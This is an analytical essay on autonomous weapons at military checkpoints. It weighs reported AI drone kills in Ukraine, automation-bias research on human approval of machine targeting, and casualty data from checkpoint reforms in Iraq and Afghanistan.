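Telling friend from threat is mostly easier for a Patriot battery than for a checkpoint gun. Allied pilots carry equipment made to identify them, fly planned routes and belong to the same coalition as the battery. A family driving home has none of these protections. The checkpoint gun's main advantage is that it can warn a driver and track his response, if he has time to respond.

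### Ukraine

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front line near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator Mode", set to find and attack targets by themselves. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed" and that there was no connection to the drones and no video.

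Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and people concluded from what they found that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This was a one-off test, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. The only witness on record is a manufacturer who wants those rules changed. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies his account with "if true", and the German broadcaster ntv's headline, *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), also presents it as a claim.

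Even if every detail is right, the test reveals almost nothing about discrimination. The drones had orders to attack whatever they found in an area that the Ukrainians presumably took to hold only enemies, which is the same assumption that Samsung's engineers made about the DMZ. Nobody knows whether the drones passed over anyone they should have spared or what most of them hit. Suppose, generously, that all ten had found and correctly attacked a soldier. By the formula used earlier for testing a classifier, ten successes in a row would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 26 per cent:

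(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

The Zaporizhzhia case has better physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone shaped like a small aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the city. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48 (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026).

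Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of that drone and similar ones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports their findings, which The New York Times published in August. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it navigated by and code listing the kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

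The investigators concluded from this that a person had chosen the petrol station, and that the software was supposed to pick a target on arrival, probably the propane tanks. But the drone never reached the tanks; it failed to get round a building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, according to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026).

So the drone apparently killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii because it flew badly, or because the people who launched it had sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, and not because it mistook them for something else. Their deaths are not evidence of how often software would mistake a harmless driver for an attacker. The case does show that someone was prepared to use such a weapon among civilians while it was still experimental. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

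All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, though American reporters saw the wreckage of two of the drones and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the published account. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering, but it would take a recording of the drone's video and decisions to show what the software had selected in the last few seconds.

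Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this will be a general problem, because when a drone flies without a link to its operator, it may be impossible to verify what it detected or which target it selected, even after the attack. The Bakhmut account lists two dead soldiers and a truck, and the Zaporizhzhia account lists three dead civilians, but like the Iraq war logs, neither includes the denominator needed to calculate an error rate. A gun at a fixed checkpoint could record every car that passed, so an army could calculate an error rate there if it wanted to.

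### Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

Most proposals for keeping autonomous weapons safe have a person approve each shot or stand ready to stop it. Velez-Green prefers a gun that fires by itself under supervision, because waves of attackers could overwhelm an operator who had to approve each shot from several guns. He admits that the supervisor would probably be too late to save the first innocent people the gun shot at, and could only switch it off afterwards. At a checkpoint, the first wrongful burst can kill everyone in a car, so only requiring approval before the shot could save them.

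The Tornado's crew died even though the Patriot crew had to approve the launch. The Patriot crew saw the computer's symbol for a missile, and their one independent check gave the wrong result. Someone approving shots at a checkpoint would be in the same position if all they saw was a red box around a car.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested whether people would stand by a correct judgement when a robot contradicted it. Participants playing drone operators saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. They then saw one image again without its symbol, and had to remember whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their minds.

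Participants reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed. About 70 per cent of their first judgements were right, but only about half of their final ones were, which is no better than guessing. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Participants had reason to take the task seriously, because the researchers had first shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a strike can cause.

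Suppose that software at a checkpoint wrongly flags 100 harmless cars. A soldier judging by himself would clear 90 of them. If the flag makes him reverse two-thirds of those correct judgements, he clears only 30, and the gun fires on the other 70. Requiring his approval still spares some drivers, but far fewer than if he had judged alone.

Real soldiers might do less harm than these results suggest. The participants were not trained operators, they saw the images only briefly, and a person who is unsure of his memory may sensibly listen to someone else. An army would also probably not buy a machine that gave random advice. But a machine that is usually right can still raise mostly false alarms. In the earlier example of a million vehicles, the classifier was right about 99.9 per cent of them, yet only one alarm in 100 was real. An approver who saw only the alarms would get worse advice than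 Holbrook's participants did.

Wrong advice also misleads experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read breast scans with what they thought was AI assistance. The most experienced readers got about 82 per cent of the scans right when the suggested category was correct, but about 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from about 80 per cent to 20. Experience therefore gave only partial protection, and the radiologists did not face an approaching car, as soldiers at a checkpoint do.

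Some people trust automated systems too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on how the gun works might therefore make new soldiers trust it too much.

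*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI help did better on average than people without it. But they did worse than either the person or the software alone, whichever was better, mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the software to begin with, while adding a person tended to make the results worse when the software was better.

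For a checkpoint, that suggests dividing the work between software and soldiers according to what each does well. Radar can measure whether a car is slowing, and a soldier who overruled it because the car looked fast would probably be wrong. A soldier may be better at recognising that seven men with a coffin are going to a funeral. To use that judgement, he needs a view of the road, a moment to look, and a screen that shows the software's measurements as well as its conclusion. A message such as "Slowing, will stop at 40 metres", unlike "Threat, 95 per cent", gives him something he can check against what he sees.

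Holbrook's participants made up their own minds before seeing the machine's answer and still deferred to it, so having him do the same may not be enough.

A more promising safeguard is to let the software advise only against shooting. It would alert soldiers when it detected braking, passengers or some other sign that a car was harmless, but it would not flag suspicious cars. Soldiers who trusted it too much, a tendency called automation bias, would hold their fire when they should have shot, which would increase the risk to people at the post rather than to drivers. Attackers who learned which signs the software detected would imitate them. Nobody appears to have tested such a system with soldiers.

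## How far have other measures cut the deaths?

Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan tried to reduce checkpoint shootings while keeping human gunners. They slowed approaching cars, gave soldiers lasers to warn drivers, and ordered soldiers to be patient. A fair test of an autonomous weapon would compare it with a soldier working under all these measures.

### What each measure changes

Speed bumps slow even drivers who haven't understood a checkpoint's warnings. After the Calipari shooting, US military investigators recommended temporary speed bumps and spike strips, signs in Arabic and English, and a campaign to teach Iraqis how to approach a checkpoint, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Pentagon should implement its own recommendations to protect civilians, U.S. forces*.

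Barriers also make it less dangerous to wait. By the formula in the section on firing thresholds, a gunner protecting five soldiers should fire once the chance of an attack reaches 29 per cent. Suppose concrete blocks hold every car so far away that a bomb kills one person in every two attacks, instead of five each time. M falls from 5 to 0.5, and the threshold rises:

2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 80 per cent

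A soldier behind the blocks then has much of the freedom to wait that Arkin hoped to get from a robot.

Convoys are harder to protect this way. Stars and Stripes reported that Colonel Brian Jones, who commanded a brigade in Iraq, asked for kits of sawhorses, cones, signs and spike mats to block the road well beyond the first and last vehicles. These kits help only when a convoy has halted, because a moving convoy can't keep the equipment in place around it.

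Lasers can warn a driver much earlier than a shout can. In 2006 the US military began equipping thousands of rifles in Iraq with a green laser that dazzles drivers. According to the manufacturer's figures in the Los Angeles Times' *A Safer Weapon, With Risks*, the beam is a strong deterrent from about 300 metres but can harm the eyes at about 70 metres or closer. A car at 60 km/h takes almost 14 seconds to travel from 300 metres away to 70. If the gunner first sees it at 100 metres, he has less than two seconds to use the laser safely.

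Counting people and using better optics both help a gunner tell civilians from combatants. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis pointed out that a soldier looking through a sniper's sight can tell a long-handled tool from a rifle.

Telling local people the rules makes every warning more informative. In the earlier siren example, 90 per cent of harmless drivers and 10 per cent of attackers brake when they hear the siren, so failing to brake multiplies the odds of an attack by nine. If a public campaign raised the first figure to 98 per cent, only two harmless drivers in 100 would look suspicious, instead of ten, and failing to brake would multiply the odds by 45.

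Local soldiers may recognise ordinary behaviour that foreign soldiers find threatening. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis reported that foreign troops in Afghanistan tended to harm fewer civilians when they operated with Afghan forces than when they operated alone. That may be partly because commanders chose quieter places for joint operations. In Amiriyah, the presence of Iraqi soldiers at an intersection did not prevent an American from shooting Yasser Salihee there.

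An order to be patient works best together with lights, barriers and signals, which give the soldier something to learn while he waits.

### How warnings fail

Shouting often fails because the driver doesn't understand it. Lieutenant General Chiarelli complained that most of his young soldiers could not speak Arabic. The American reporter Annia Ciezadlo, quoted in *The Gray Zone Between War and Peace* (2005), said her Iraqi drivers had often accelerated when soldiers screamed at them, because they were terrified and thought the soldiers were telling them to get out. Shouting louder at such a driver will make things worse, and a gunner who takes acceleration as proof of an attack will misread the driver.

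Warning shots can frighten drivers in the same way, and they can also hit people. Chiarelli said that some ricocheted and that soldiers aimed others badly. The Los Angeles Times reported that he asked a group of about three dozen soldiers newly arrived in Iraq whether they had been trained to fire a warning shot with a rifle, and only a few raised their hands.

Shots meant only to stop a car can kill the people inside. In the Ramadi shooting of June 2005, a marine fired at the front grille of a car with 11 people in it. According to the log that Truthout reproduces, the family had put their children on the floor, and the shots apparently went through the car at that height. Seven people died, two of them children. Counting the people in the car might not have saved them either, because a gunner can't see children lying on the floor.

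In September 2008, soldiers in a convoy in northern Iraq shouted and waved at an approaching pickup truck and showed their weapons. The driver, an elderly man with cataracts, did not react. When they fired warning shots, he understood and tried to stop, but his brakes were too poor, and the soldiers killed him.

A siren might have reached him sooner, as it might have reached the driver with very poor eyesight whom marines shot in 2006.

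### Iraq in 2005 and 2006

US officers began to change checkpoint procedures in 2005, and Chiarelli pushed harder for changes after he arrived in January 2006. In April he ordered senior commanders to investigate every serious casualty in an escalation-of-force incident, according to Macdonald. The military also made videos to teach soldiers that an erratic driver might be a distracted mother with a car full of children.

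The official figures improved quickly. Together, the reports by Macdonald and Stars and Stripes roughly show both how many people died and how often an incident ended in a death.

| Period | Incidents a week | Civilian deaths a week | Deaths per 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 77 | 7 | 9 |
| Eight weeks in early 2006 | About 75 | About 4 | 5 |
| June 2006 | About 50 | 1 | 2 |

If these figures are right, soldiers at first had about as many alarming encounters as before but killed fewer people in them. That would be consistent with soldiers giving better warnings or being more patient. The number of encounters fell later. However, the 2005 incident total comes from an unconfirmed source, and the June figure of 50 covers only one unusually quiet week.

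The Los Angeles Times reported in May that soldiers were shooting to stop vehicles about eight times a day, down from about sixteen. The earlier figure is hard to reconcile with Stars and Stripes, which had counted only about ten incidents a day earlier in the year, including those without shots. The two newspapers may have used different definitions, but both reported a decline.

The low of June 2006 apparently did not last. Over the year to mid-2007, soldiers killed or wounded about 36 civilians a month, or about eight a week, in the incidents covered by the briefing for General Petraeus. In early 2006 they had killed or wounded at least 11 a week. So the longer-term improvement was closer to a quarter than to the three-quarters drop in weekly deaths.

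The leaked logs show a larger drop, from about 25 civilian deaths a month in 2005 (nearly 300 in total) to about seven a month from May 2006 to the end of 2009 (320 in total). But during part of that later period, the war had calmed down and Iraqi forces had taken over many of the checkpoints.

Lasers can't explain the first part of the fall, because the pilot project that equipped rifles with them began only in 2006. The fall may also have had causes unrelated to the reforms. The Los Angeles Times noted that suicide bombers had recently aimed mostly at Iraqis, while most attacks on American troops used roadside bombs. Soldiers who expected fewer car bombs may have held their fire longer even without new orders. Commanders also started the reforms after an exceptionally bad year, and deaths often fall after such a year even if nobody intervenes.

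Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis describes the 2005 changes as "widely seen as successful". It adds that the headquarters in Iraq still complained later in the war about having too few non-lethal devices and too little training in using them.

### Afghanistan from 2008 to 2013

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted civilians who died after failing to heed warnings near military convoys or at checkpoints. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic reproduces the mission's figures, which cover Afghan and international forces together. The last column of the table, calculated by subtraction, shows the other civilian deaths these forces caused, most of them in air strikes.

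| Year | Convoy and checkpoint deaths | Other civilian deaths caused by the same forces |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 41 | 787 |
| 2009 | 36 | 560 |
| 2010 | 45 | 395 |
| 2011 | 38 | 372 |
| 2012 | 14 | 302 |
| 2013 | 31 | 310 |

McChrystal tightened the rules after he took command in 2009, but convoy and checkpoint deaths stayed close to 40 a year for the next two years. Over roughly the same period the coalition grew, from about 50,000 troops at the end of 2008 to 130,000 at the end of 2010, so civilian deaths per soldier fell by more than half. Many of the new troops may seldom have left their bases, however.

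The coalition's own records are more favourable to McChrystal. *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019) cites an earlier finding that casualties from escalation of force fell by 50 per cent after the new directives. However, the UN figures here cover only deaths and include those that Afghan forces caused, while the coalition counted the dead and wounded from its own operations and made its own judgement of who was a civilian.

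In 2012 the UN count of deaths fell 63 per cent, from 38 to 14. The coalition had issued new procedures for escalation of force that year, and the UN mission took the drop as a sign of greater efforts to tell civilians from real threats and to use non-lethal alternatives. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if people always died three at a time, a year with so few deaths would occur only about once in a century at the earlier average.

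A general lull in the fighting does not explain the drop either, since other civilian deaths fell by only 19 per cent. The coalition also shrank in 2012, but only by about a fifth. The new procedures are therefore a plausible cause of much of the drop. The evidence would be stronger if the low number had lasted for several years.

Instead, deaths rose to 31 in 2013. Afghan forces caused most of them, so international forces caused at most 15, about as many as all forces combined in 2012. The coalition may well have kept its improvement. By September 2012, the Afghan government was leading more than 80 per cent of security operations, according to Science (2014), so Afghan soldiers were probably making many more of these decisions. The clinic infers from the later casualties that the coalition had not passed its reforms on to them.

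Afghan soldiers spoke the language and knew how people drove, but this was not enough to prevent civilian deaths at checkpoints. Local knowledge may help a soldier interpret what he sees, but he still needs a clear procedure and ways to warn people before shooting.

Less traffic near the troops could also have lowered the count in 2012, but nobody recorded how many vehicles approached them. After years of shootings, many Afghans had probably learned to pull over as soon as they saw a convoy. That would have reduced deaths even if the soldiers' judgement had not improved.

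Shortland and colleagues analysed coalition data from 2010 to 2013 and found that coalition forces caused fewer civilian casualties overall, but the results varied with the tactic the troops used. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Recounting the dead*, a summary of the study, adds that the trend differed between regions and that close air support killed the most civilians. The overall fall does not mean that casualties fell at every checkpoint.

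Early counts can also make a reform look more effective than it was. Science compared two versions of the coalition's data for 2010 and found that later investigations had raised the number of casualties attributed to its forces by 15 per cent. A commander who compares last year's final count with this year's provisional one may see a fall in casualties that did not happen.

### Did restraint cost soldiers' lives?

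Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that efforts to protect Afghan civilians had "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness or increase in friendly force casualties". This is important evidence against the fear that patience at a checkpoint moves the deaths from drivers to soldiers.

Christopher Kolenda, a former US Army commander in Afghanistan, reached a similar conclusion in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (2016). He compared 2006, before the coalition's first order on protecting civilians, with 2012. The rate at which troops died in ground fighting, adjusted for the size of the force, was 7 per cent lower in 2012. It had risen sharply in between, which he attributes to newly arrived American troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds.

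Kolenda also writes that by 2012 the reforms had reduced coalition-caused deaths by 69 per cent. He starts from 828 deaths in 2008, which he attributes to international forces, but the clinic gives the same number for international and Afghan forces together, so the true fall may have been smaller. Kolenda advised three of the commanders who carried out the reforms, so he was partly judging his own work.

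Both findings cover raids, air strikes and battles as well as shootings at approaching cars, so neither isolates the decision to fire at a car. An extra bombing or two at checkpoints would hardly show in the totals. The best support for applying the findings to checkpoints is McChrystal's remark that he knew of no one his troops had shot in such incidents who had proved a threat. If nearly everyone soldiers shoot is harmless, waiting longer can let only a few attackers through. In Iraq, where gunners did sometimes stop car bombs, waiting could have done more harm.

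Restraint may even protect soldiers. Shortland and colleagues cite research finding that, in an average-sized Afghan district, each coalition incident with two civilian casualties led to one more insurgent attack over the next six weeks. In Iraq, Chiarelli likewise told Stars and Stripes that every such shooting created more people who would attack his troops. On that view, gunners who shoot harmless drivers gradually raise the base rate of attacks on their own roads.

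### Practising under threat

Soldiers can practise deciding whether to fire before they face that decision at a checkpoint. Several veterans who served between 2003 and 2011 told the Harvard clinic that they had received little or no training specifically on hostile intent. From 2009, the US military added exercises based on real incidents, in which troops practised the warning steps and tactical patience.

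Experiments suggest that practice improves frightened people's aim more easily than their judgement. In a 2011 experiment by Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, some of the 27 police officers trained against an opponent who fired soap cartridges at them, while the others trained without that threat. Only the officers who had trained under fire kept their accuracy afterwards when an opponent shot back, and they still did so four months later.

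Better aim would help a gunner put a warning shot into the road instead of through a windscreen, but it wouldn't help him decide whether to fire. After three weeks of training in the group's 2015 experiment, officers still shot more harmless suspects when under threat.

Training people to stop an action they have already begun may do more to improve the decision to shoot. In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) found that people shot more civilians in a simulator if they were worse at stopping an action. General impulsiveness did not predict those errors. After practice at withholding responses, participants shot fewer civilians in the simulator.

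Quicker self-control matters most when a soldier has a fraction of a second to decide, as when a foot patrol is surprised at a corner. A gunner who has watched a car for five seconds usually fires because he believes it is a bomb, and quicker self-control would not correct that belief. It might still have helped in Tal Afar, where most of the patrol opened fire almost immediately after the first shots.

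### Lessons that armies forgot

Human Rights Watch urged the US military in October 2003 to mark its checkpoints with lights and large Arabic signs, and to tell Iraqis how to behave at them. American investigators recommended similar measures after Calipari's death in 2005. In March 2006, Stars and Stripes still called the information campaign "long-delayed".

Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that the lessons troops had learned in Iraq about escalation of force did not appear to have reached Afghanistan. It wanted someone in the US military to be permanently responsible for reducing civilian casualties, because the groups that had made progress dealt only with Afghanistan. Kolenda, Reid and colleagues (2016), in *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm*, drew on more than 60 interviews and concluded that leadership, training and data analysis had mattered most. They warned that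 without these, armies quickly lose such lessons.

In 2022 the Pentagon launched its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which required deeper planning before attacks, including up-to-date maps of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

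Members of Congress warned that the administration was endangering American troops and might be breaking the law, Rose (2026) reported in *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*. Senior officers had advised Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to keep the civilian-protection programme. The criticism might lead to its partial restoration, according to Rose and Allam (2026) in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

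That report appeared in August 2026. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that in September an international group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters without an American delegation, although the United States had helped found the group. In October, Zahn (2026) wrote in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the US military had still not accounted for dozens of victims from the year before.

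The programme's planning tools would have been of little use to a gunner with six seconds to decide. Its staff and records matter more for checkpoints, because someone has to notice that drivers keep missing the same signal and tell the next unit. An autonomous gun would also need such people to find out whether the drivers it shot were harmless.

### Which measures would also help a machine?

| Measure | Effect on an autonomous gun |
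|---|---|
| Barriers and speed bumps | Help as much as they help a soldier: sensors get more time, and a bomb stays farther from people |
| Lasers and sirens | Help, and the gun could switch the laser off at the distance where it harms eyes |
| Counting heads | Helps in good light, until attackers bring passengers or dummies |
| Telling local people the rules | Helps if they also learn what signals from an unmanned post mean |
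| Local soldiers | Help only if they can advise the gun's operators or label its training data |
| Orders to be patient | Become a setting, which the gun keeps to until someone changes it |
| Training under threat | Has no equivalent, because the gun has no fear to overcome |

The measures that help a machine most, such as barriers and sirens, also let a frightened soldier wait before firing, so their benefits overlap with the machine's main advantage. Suppose soldiers on one road wrongly shoot eight drivers a year, and a machine would halve that number. The machine would spare four drivers a year if the army installed it first, but only one if speed bumps, lights and sirens had already cut the shootings to two.

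The army could still want an autonomous system for that one driver. But speed bumps and signs are cheap, soldiers can put them up in an afternoon, and unlike an autonomous system, they don't have to be tested first for whether they can tell a civilian from a bomber.
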